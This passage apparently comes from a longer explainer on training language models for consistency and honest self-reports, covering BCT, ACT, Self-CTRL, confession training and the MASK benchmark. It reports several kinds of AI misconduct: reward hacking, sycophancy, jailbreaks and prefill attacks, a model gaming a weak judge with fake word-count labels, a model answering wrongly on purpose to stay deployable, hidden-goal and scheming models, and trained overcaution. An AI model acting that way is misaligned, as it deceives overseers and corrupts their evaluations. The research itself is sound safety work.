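*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested BCT on newer models and added a second method, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT tries to make the model's internal activations similar on the two prompts, and doesn't train on its answers directly.

They first checked whether this could work. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it read a clean prompt, then copied that activity into the model as it read the altered prompt. The share of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying the activity at a single layer raised the share to only 65%.

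ACT trains the model to produce the clean activity by itself. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x′) is the activity of the model in training as it reads the altered prompt, and h₀(x) is the activity of the original model as it reads the clean one. If the activity at some position were (1.0, 0.2) for the clean prompt and (0.7, 0.6) for the altered one, that position would contribute 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The original model's activity stays fixed, so training can't reduce the loss by changing how the model reads clean prompts.

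The method compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues use the example "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" Here the method compares the tokens in the question but not those in the remark about the expert.

The two methods change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to Gemma 3 4B, its responses to the two prompts became more alike, but its internal activity on them became less alike. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that a model treats two situations alike internally.

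### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested for sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to MMLU questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
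| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the questions without suggestions changed by at most 2.5 points. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its own, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

They also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. Jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 67.8% of the time before training, 52.2% after ACT and 2.9% after BCT. BCT also made the model overcautious. Before training, Gemini answered 98.1% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT.

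Irpan and colleagues' main stated assumption is that the model already behaves well on clean prompts. Otherwise the training could make it "consistently *unsafe*". For jailbreaks, they kept only the examples in which the model had refused the undisguised request. Developers who wanted honesty would need a similar filter to keep only honest answers to clean prompts. On questions that nobody can check, they would already have to know which answers were honest.

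### Other targets and other kinds of pressure

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods that match other internal quantities. AttCT matches attention, meaning which earlier tokens the model draws on as it reads each new one. MLPCT matches activity in the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. The table gives averages over five models. The second column shows how much of the original tendency to follow suggestions remained. The third comes from a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, on which a model with no sycophancy would score 50%.

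| Method | Suggestion-following that remained | Agreement with users' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 84% |
| AttCT | 1.9% | 84% |

Three of the methods removed most or nearly all of the fault they trained against, but the models kept agreeing with users' opinions. BCT's average for agreeing with opinions was lower mostly because one model, Gemma 3 27B, fell from 92% to 46%.

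BCT did much worse here than in 2025, and it did much worse on jailbreaks too. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT cut the success rate of disguised requests from 76.4% to 11.0%, while Gautam and colleagues found that the rate rose from 49% to 51%. The two studies used different training prompts and settings, so the size of either result may not carry over to a new setup.

Gautam and colleagues also tried four new kinds of pressure, and BCT worked well on all of them. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. BCT removed the extra compliance this produced in both models tested, while ACT raised it from 36% to 80% in one of the models. Internal methods like ACT couldn't work because a language model reads from left to right, so its activity on the prompt is the same whether or not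 words follow it, and the loss has nothing to correct.

Another attack changes what a model says about itself. After reading 32 innocuous biographical facts about a tyrant or a fictional villain, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted that identity in 93% of its answers. Training it with BCT only on facts about Hitler reduced this to zero for all 44 characters tested, including scientists and artists. Because prompts can change what a model believes about itself, the training may have stabilized that belief or only the answers, and the test doesn't show which.

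The third pressure was repeated rejection. After a user had rejected 20 replies in a row, 62% of Gemma's responses to everyday requests and 89% of its responses to puzzles showed strong distress. BCT, with calm replies as targets, reduced both figures to zero, while the internal methods mostly made the distress worse. BCT also worked on models that misbehaved only when a prompt repeated an instruction from their training. With that instruction in the prompt, 29% to 40% of their answers were harmful, and BCT reduced this share to close to zero.

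Training against one pressure can affect another. BCT against jailbreaks more than halved the tendency to follow suggestions, but MLPCT against sycophancy increased distress under rejection. Gautam and colleagues also report a side effect of training for calmness, but their account is inconsistent. In the main text, the success rate of harmful requests rises from 49% to 87%, while an appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would be an improvement.

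### When the user is right

Most of these tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well by ignoring users' suggestions altogether. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) checked whether models had learned to do this. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often.

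The researchers then took questions that the models got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, by about the same amount. The difference between the two drops ranged from 2 points in one direction to 7 in the other. Gupta and colleagues point out that ignoring the suggestion minimizes the loss in all these methods. They also tried making BCT's targets depend on whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the training.

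These suggestions came without any evidence, so ignoring them isn't dishonest. A model that repeats a right answer only because the user proposed it is also being sycophantic. The result is more worrying for cases where a user offers a good reason. If the reason changes what the model believes but training has taught it to repeat its earlier answer, the training has made it less honest. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

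The effect of training also depended on the format of the training prompts, in which the cue always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the errors they were meant to prevent. Training had weakened the cue's effect but left the mechanism behind it in place. Before training, a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, had carried the cue to the answer in both models. Resetting those heads after training corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

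Rate matching's apparent success on Gemma came partly from the model's tendency to answer "D". After rate matching, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model that usually answers "D" appears to resist suggestions of A, B or C. By a stricter count, rate matching did no better than BCT on Gemma when the cue came after the options.

### Models that already have a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked what happens when the model's own answers are a poor guide. They used model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test a method on it. There were four faults:

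- Reward hacking: the model games a test instead of doing the task, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs of a program.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. About 20 training examples were enough to cause this, and in all of them the user's answer was right.

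They induced these faults in seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model wrote or chose new answers to about 500 prompts and was then trained on them. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate model chooses one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with one the model gives in another format. In self-refinement, the model revises a draft. In self-rewarding, the model grades its own answer and is trained on the answer with the grade attached.

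Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their totals for the four faults add up to 682. They seem to count 80 runs of BCT and ACT together in the text but list 80 of each in the tables. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in half, and sycophancy in only 25%.

The next table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared in models with up to 20 billion parameters. The figures for the five labelling methods come from the appendix table of averages, and each is based on about 25 runs. Elsewhere the paper reports diverse decoding's effect on reward hacking as −21.5, which apparently differs from the figure here because it includes the largest models. Each figure for BCT, ACT and the control in the last row is based on 20 runs.

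| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
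| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Before this training, reward hacking and sycophancy each appeared about 77% of the time on average, and emergent misalignment 18%. ACT and BCT therefore removed nearly all the emergent misalignment. Results varied widely between runs, and only six of the 28 combinations of method and fault showed a statistically significant change after correction for multiple tests. Four of these changes were reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment under BCT and ACT. The other two were increases in sycophancy under ACT and under self-confidence.

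#### Scores on TruthfulQA

The appendices also report scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. These scores are the most direct evidence on whether consistency leads to truth. Models averaged 35% to 39% after the five labelling methods, 6.0% after ACT and 1.2% after BCT. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the two methods that reduced reward hacking the most produced models that almost never answered truthfully.

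Besides becoming less truthful, these models seem to have lost general ability. They averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while models trained with the labelling methods averaged about 52%. On the science test GPQA, where guessing also scores 25%, they scored 5.0% and 1.5%, so many of their answers were probably unusable. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety. Some of the apparent improvement may result from the lost capability, since a model that can hardly answer questions is also less able to game a test.

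TruthfulQA measures accuracy rather than honesty, and there are no scores from before the consistency training to show how much the training changed accuracy. The reported averages also conflict. The 482 runs of the labelling methods average about 37% in the table grouped by method, but the same number of runs average about 11% in the table grouped by starting model.

### Choosing answers or changing the training data

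Africa and Mani's theory covers methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has the fault. They prove in Proposition 3.2 that if η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and drawing more candidates never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, both results reverse. This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so keeping the top answer moves the training data towards whatever is common among high-scoring answers.

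Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of those are faulty, compared with 40% of the rest. A random answer is faulty 50% of the time. Among three candidates, at least one has a high score 87.5% of the time. If a high-scoring answer is chosen whenever there is one, the chosen answer is faulty with probability 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4, or 57.5%. With 16 candidates, this rises to almost 60%. If both groups were equally faulty, choosing by score would not change how often the answer is faulty.

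In the experiments, the scores were only weakly related to the faults. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the share of answers showing reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across score groups. Choosing among such answers could change the rate by a few points, far less than many of the changes Africa and Mani observed. They also varied the number of candidates on Llama 3.1 8B. With self-rewarding, using a single candidate reduced reward hacking by 22.0 points, while choosing among eight had no effect. With diverse decoding, using a single candidate reduced it by 14.6 points, while choosing between two increased it by 9.8.

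They conclude that most of the effect came from a shift in the training data. The answers a method produces differ in style and content from the model's usual output, and training on them changes the model even if nobody picks the best ones. Greedy self-training, the control in the table, tests this idea by having the model write an answer, picking the most likely token at each step, and then training it on that answer without any scoring or comparison. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which matched or beat most of the consistency methods.

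The control supports their conclusion for the weaker methods but doesn't account for the largest reductions in reward hacking. In matched runs, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control did, and BCT by 34.4 points more.

The control left average sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five labelling methods raised it, so scoring or revising answers may have contributed to the increase. The evidence for this is weak. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, and multi-view consistency was the only labelling method with a statistically significant difference from the control. The control also generated its answers with less randomness than most of the other methods. In a further test that used an outside reward model to choose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though it rose by only 1.5 points on average.

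Africa and Mani suggest that the faults responded differently because training for agreement strengthens stable habits and breaks up unstable ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from repeating the same question to guessing the test cases.

Stability can depend on model size. In the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment always fell, by an average of 22.2 points, but reward hacking never fell and rose by an average of 23.0 points. Africa and Mani think larger models may carry out reward-hacking strategies more coherently. They treat this as exploratory because there were so few runs.

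### Why the 2025 and 2026 sycophancy results differ

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' 2025 experiments but increased it on average in Africa and Mani's 2026 experiments. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. The 2025 models mostly answered well when the prompt didn't pressure them, so training them to copy those answers spread good behaviour. The 2026 models were already sycophantic, and even their answers to prompts without pressure often contained the fault that the training was supposed to remove.

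The same thing could happen with the coding agent that failed to fix its bug. Suppose it reports success when asked neutrally and admits the failure only when an engineer warns that a false report would be dangerous. If trainers treat the neutral question as the clean prompt and the warning as an irrelevant cue, BCT will train the agent to report success in both cases, removing its only honest answer.

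The explanation is sound in principle but doesn't fully fit the experiment. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no user's answer for the model to agree with. The training also differed. Irpan and colleagues took their targets from the original model, whereas Africa and Mani recalculated them at every step, apparently from the model in training, so the targets could drift. Another possible cause, given the low test scores, is that the model could no longer work out the divisor and just accepted the user's answer.

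A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence that the starting point matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points across the five labelling methods in the base model, which had learned only to predict text before the researchers induced the fault. The average change was −0.2 points in the version that its developers had also trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The protection was specific to sycophancy, because reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both versions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

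They induced all four faults artificially and caution that faults arising in ordinary training may respond differently. They also caution that language models judged many of the results. They did not test scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, so their hypothesis implies that consistency training could strengthen it.

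## Training self-descriptions to match behaviour

When a coding agent says that it never edits test files, developers can check the record of its edits. If the record contains edited test files, the agent's description is false, whereas a contradiction between two answers about a bug doesn't show which answer is false. Once training removes the mismatch between description and record, the description is true, at least for the conduct the trainers observed.

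Training can remove the mismatch by changing either the agent's self-description or its behaviour. The agent can start admitting that it edits test files, or it can stop editing them. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia can only correct the error by changing its answer, because its behaviour doesn't affect which city is the capital.

### Self-CTRL

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a training method around this choice. The model answers a general question q, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, with a description m. In a separate context, it gives a response y to a specific request x of that kind. A consistency function φ(m, y) gives a high score if the description predicts the response. Training minimizes the average of

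L = −φ(m, y) × [λ log π(y | x) + (1 − λ) log π(m | q)]

where π is the probability the model gives to each output. Here λ decides which side moves. When it is 0, only the descriptions change, which Pres and colleagues call explanation training. When it is 1, only the behaviour changes, and at 0.5 both do. Explanation training is closer to training for honesty. Behaviour training teaches the model to keep its word, which is useful but gives it no practice in admitting faults.

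#### Coins with hidden biases

The cleaner of their two experiments used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and a chance of heads between 10% and 90%. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce sequences of flips for all of them, and to state the chance of heads for half of them. For the other half, they trained it only on flips, and it could imitate those coins but couldn't state how biased they were.

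Explanation training then used 40 of the coins the model couldn't describe and left out the other ten. The model produced 100 flips of a coin and, separately, stated its chance of heads, p. With h heads and t tails, the score was

φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

Suppose 70% of the flips are heads. Reporting 70% scores −0.61, reporting 90% scores −0.76, and reporting 50% scores −0.69. The accurate report scores highest and a noncommittal one loses reward, whereas a contradiction penalty doesn't penalise vague answers. An extra training term kept the flips close to the original ones, so the model couldn't improve its score by changing how it flipped the coins.

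Pres and colleagues scored the reports with R², which is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports no better than giving every coin the average bias, and negative for worse ones. Measured against the model's own flips, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten coins left out of training. A comparison model that had learned the true biases of the 40 coins directly scored 0.62 on the same ten. Ten coins and one random seed are too few to rank the two methods, but the model had clearly learned something about describing itself that also applied to coins it hadn't trained on.

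#### Rules about refusing requests

The other experiment concerned requests that a model might refuse, in ten categories such as privacy and hate speech. For a given kind of request, the model had to state what it would not write, what it would write, and under what conditions. Eight copies of the original model then judged whether the model's response to an actual request followed the rule it had stated. Four copies were told to follow different moral theories, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject them. These judges should disagree more about a vague rule than about a precise one.

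To test the rules, the researchers had an outside auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, write new requests near the boundary each rule described. Before training, the model refused only 36% of the requests that its own rule implied it would refuse. After explanation training, it refused 92% of such requests and answered 99% of those the rule allowed. The refusal rate was 91% after mixed training and 62% after behaviour training.

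In another test, Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests written without reference to the rules. By the measure Pres and colleagues used, its accuracy was 73% without reading the rules. Accuracy fell to about 71% when Gemini read the rules from before explanation training, and rose to about 95% when it read those from after the training.

The researchers also trained models with judges given only the rule or only the response. On validation requests, agreement between rules and responses reached 0.42 when the judge was given only rules, compared with 0.84 for explanation training. The gap was smaller when the judge was given only responses, 0.61 compared with 0.77 for behaviour training. On the auditor's first test, the model trained on responses alone did slightly better than the one from behaviour training, so judging responses against an explicit rule seems to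 have added little there.

The rules show how explanation training achieved the match. When one user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize, the trained model wrote it. The model's rule for requests about human control over AI now excluded only severe and unrelated harms, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems, and all eight jurors judged that the response complied with it. The rule was true and gave a more candid account of how little the model refused, but it did not address human control over AI, which was the subject of the question.

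Narrow rules probably made the 92% easier to reach. Given one such rule, the auditor asked how to obtain a person's Social Security number from a name and date of birth, which a safety-trained model is very likely to refuse. Given a broader rule from the behaviour-trained model, the auditor asked for a sample passport number for an invented person, and it is much less clear whether a model would refuse that. The test with 400 requests doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the descriptions became more informative.

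Behaviour training instead changed the model's behaviour to match its self-descriptions. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 10%.

A model's self-description can match its behaviour and still be uninformative. In early versions of the method, models often adopted the rule "be safe" for every kind of request. This might be accurate by the model's own idea of safety, but an auditor can't use it to predict when the model will refuse. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues required specific criteria, used the varied jury and, when training behaviour, penalized refusals the rule didn't require. The method still worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which seldom refused anything, because a vague rule fits almost constant compliance as well as a precise one does. Pres and colleagues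 also expect the training to miss rare behaviours that don't appear in the sampled responses.

### The general argument for self-consistency

In a position paper, Pres and colleagues place this method in a larger programme. They distinguish self-description, where training changes what a model reports about itself, from self-alignment, where training changes its behaviour to fit the report. One application is calibration, in which a model states its chance of answering a question correctly and trainers compare this with how often it does so over many attempts. Another is to ask a model for a prompt that would make it break a given rule, then run the prompt to see whether it does. They expect each kind of training to help the other, since a model is easier to describe when it behaves well and easier to correct when its description is accurate.

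On honesty, they concede that if people judge whether an explanation fits, a model can learn to give plausible explanations, which easily persuade people. They also concede that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere may encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, including how developers train and test it. The model could use this picture to behave well under scrutiny and differently elsewhere, while its answers under scrutiny remain perfectly coherent.

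Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report a deceptive aim, and that checks across many situations make deception harder to sustain. The coin experiment gives the first claim some support, since accurate self-description extended to new cases. But that experiment didn't reward the model for hiding a bias. A model with a deceptive aim may have an incentive to hide it, and trainers who don't know about the aim can't score how accurately the model describes it.

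### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to train self-reports. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

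OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misconduct. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misconduct that went unconfessed must be higher, because the total includes cases where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. Almost all the failures to confess that the researchers examined came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

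A further experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is encouraging, because the unreliable judge corrupted the answers but not the confessions. However, the experiment had no matching run without the confession reward, so it doesn't show how accurate the confessions would have become anyway.

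#### The path of least resistance

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it earns more reward by cheating. If it then denies cheating in its confession, it might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it can instead show exactly how it fooled the tests, and if the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

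The argument resembles the claim that truth is the easiest way to stay consistent, but it is stronger in one respect. Separating the two rewards is meant to remove the extra reward for an undetected falsehood. If it does, honesty earns more reward whenever the judge rejects false denials more often than true admissions. This should usually be the case for a crude trick, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

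This training can fail when the judge can't tell what happened. Suppose an agent has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time. The judge would accept an admission only 90% of the time, because it requires a technical explanation that the judge sometimes misunderstands. The agent might do just as well by confessing to a trivial fault, such as a poorly named variable, and leaving out the tampering. A human simulator would report "no problems", which is as hard to check as the original work.

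Defenders can answer that a model can rarely predict exactly which denials the judge will accept, so admitting misconduct is the safer habit, especially when the judge has more computing time than the model. Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat, so that they know what an honest confession should contain even when an ordinary judge would miss the cheating. Whether the habit would then extend to other tampering depends on whether the model treats the planted cases as typical, and it has less reason to do so if it can recognize them as tests.

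#### What the training changed

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before confession training. Barak and colleagues compared its confessions before and after a newer version of that training. When the model had behaved well, little changed. When it had misbehaved, it more often called the misconduct a failure, where it had previously said that it was unsure. This improvement could come from greater thoroughness instead of greater honesty. A check of the model before the training found no deliberate omissions in its reports, so there may have been few lies to correct. The tests pressured the model to behave badly in its answers, but it isn't clear that they also pressured it to lie about this afterwards.

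### What carried over in self-report training

Stronger evidence comes from models that did lie in their self-reports. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one the model answered a factual question, falsely in half the conversations, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. The researchers then gave it long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost.

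The original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never claimed one that it hadn't been given. The F1 score, which falls if a model misses real objectives or reports false ones, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task. The training changed only the reports, since the model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before.

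Learning to admit errors seems to have spread to new situations mainly when the model had some dishonesty to correct. Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model to admit false answers that they had written for it, without training it to produce them. The original model was already 99% accurate about whether such answers were true. Training it to give false answers, with no admissions, lowered this accuracy to 72%.

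The other variation separated belief from truth. The researchers chose difficult questions that the model answered wrongly ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Its honesty about secret objectives mostly vanished when they trained it to call the correct answers true, against its apparent beliefs, but much of that honesty returned when they trained it to call its own wrong answers true. Rewarding accuracy on questions where a model is mistaken may therefore teach it to say what its trainers accept. The researchers treated repeated answers as a sign of belief, which was reasonable because nobody had yet trained the model to repeat itself on those questions.

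Li and colleagues note that the secret objectives came from the prompt, so admitting them meant disobeying an instruction. After the training, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%, so some of its candour may have come from being less likely to follow system instructions.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including models that had learned to lie through training. They trained five kinds of dishonest model on examples in which an assistant that has been instructed to deceive admits to those instructions or to an earlier lie. The examples were unrelated to the models' own lies. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary data such as code helped much less, so the models had not simply forgotten how to lie.

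They also tried a special format reserved for honest statements, similar to confessions. Training the model to use it worked no better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest. Giving a model a separate format for honest statements does not guarantee that it will be honest there, although the confession experiments used far more reinforcement learning on a stronger model.

Progress was slowest on a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. It exploited known quirks of reward models, such as by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and concealed why. Honesty training brought it to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. Wang and colleagues were unsure how well this model understood its own goal, so they don't know how high the figure could have gone. The other models trained to lie raise a similar doubt. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many existing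 models trained to lie don't demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both successes and failures with them hard to interpret.

Some newer methods train a small add-on, or adapter, that makes a model describe what it learned in earlier training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) leaves open whether its method gives a model real access to facts about itself that it couldn't have worked out from its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested those adapters on models with seven different implanted behaviours. The adapters missed some behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The researchers could recognize these errors because they had implanted the behaviours themselves. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method gave some correct signal in all seven cases and roughly halved the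 rate of false reports.

### Claims that conduct can't settle

Self-CTRL works because it compares a model's self-descriptions with behaviour that trainers can observe. When a model in the vault reports that the diamond is safe, trainers can compare the report only with the camera feed and the model's other answers. They could check whether the model acts as though the diamond were safe, but it may act to satisfy the camera whether or not the diamond is there. Training on self-descriptions could still help if it taught the model a general habit of reporting what it believes. The results of Li et al. and Wang et al. make this plausible, since admissions on one subject led to admissions on quite different ones. However, the researchers in both studies knew the truth, so they could tell when the habit had spread.

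Motives are a harder case than habits because different motives can produce the same behaviour. In one test by Barak and colleagues, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and deliberately gave wrong answers. Confession training seemed to make its reports on this test worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did this to stay below the limit. Checking the record of its answers could confirm the admission but not the motive.

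Trainers can sometimes predict behaviour from a motive. For example, a coding agent that wants to fix bugs will behave differently from one that wants to pass tests when the tests miss the bug. But when they expect to be inspected, a conscientious agent and one that behaves well because of the inspection will act the same. Both could describe themselves as conscientious, and a trainer who compared that description with their inspected work would give both full marks.

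## Telling an honest model from a coherent one

After developers train on contradiction flags, honest and dishonest models can both have low flag rates, just as both can describe themselves in ways that match their inspected work. Suppose that before training, 80% of honest models draw fewer than two flags per 100 pairs of answers, and only 10% of dishonest models do. If half of all models are honest, a model with so few flags has an 89% chance of being honest. If 95% of both kinds stay below two flags after training, a low flag rate leaves that chance at 50%, the same as before anyone counted flags. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers need to compare the model's answers with something that the penalty for contradictions hasn't shaped.

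### Answers with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues tests whether a model contradicts its own belief when it has a reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer. A pressure prompt gives the model a motive to answer falsely, such as by making it the spokesperson for a company with something to hide. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times, and for yes-or-no claims two indirect questions check whether the model's other answers are consistent with its belief. A judge model infers each reply's position on the claim, and a program compares the results. A statement under pressure that differs from the neutral answer counts as a lie, even if the model's belief was wrong. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

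In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of *MASK* examples and xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63.0%. Scores have since risen. In October 2026, the top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, was 96.28%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.33%, compared with 72.27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive replies raise it. Inconsistent neutral answers also raise it, because the benchmark then treats the model as having no belief to contradict. According to Scale Labs, these two groups make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If a model scores 96% and 30% of its responses fall into these groups, it has stated its belief in only 66% of the examples.

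MASK's way of counting lies could make a contradiction penalty look harmful when it isn't. Suppose a model's neutral answers vary on 30 of 100 claims, and it answers 15 of those 30 falsely under pressure. MASK counts none of the 15 as lies because the neutral answers vary. If the penalty makes the neutral answers stable and correct but doesn't change the answers under pressure, MASK counts the same 15 as lies, and the honesty score falls by 15 points.

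The opposite error is more serious. MASK and the overseer compare answers from separate contexts, so a model can satisfy both by giving the same false answer whether or not it is under pressure. A coding agent that always says it has fixed the bug would get the same perfect honesty score as one that always admits the truth. The first agent would score lower on accuracy, which MASK reports separately, but it would look ignorant rather than dishonest. Developers could reduce this problem by recording the model's neutral answers before they introduce the penalty. If the agent used to admit that repairs had failed and now denies it in every context, training has changed either what it believes or what it reports.

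About 27% of the private examples avoid the problem because they don't rely on neutral answers. The system prompt gives the model a confidential fact and encourages it to mislead the user, and the benchmark compares the reply with that fact. In one scenario, a drug company's representative knows that a recall may involve contamination but tells a customer that the packaging was faulty. A model can't hide this lie by repeating it elsewhere. However, a model that refuses to lie for an employer might still misreport its own work.

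*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also includes the recall scenario, and uses the same kind of comparison to collect about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The researchers recorded a model's answer under neutral conditions, applied pressure, and treated a conflicting answer as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, because the first labels had counted every shift towards the user's view as a lie, even though a user's hint can alter an uncertain answer by chance. Hopkins and colleagues add that a model playing a company representative may hold different beliefs while in that role.

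They used the labels to train models to detect their own lies, and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but on other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. A false story that a model developed under a contradiction penalty would probably be a new kind of lie, so the lower scores better indicate how well such a detector would work.

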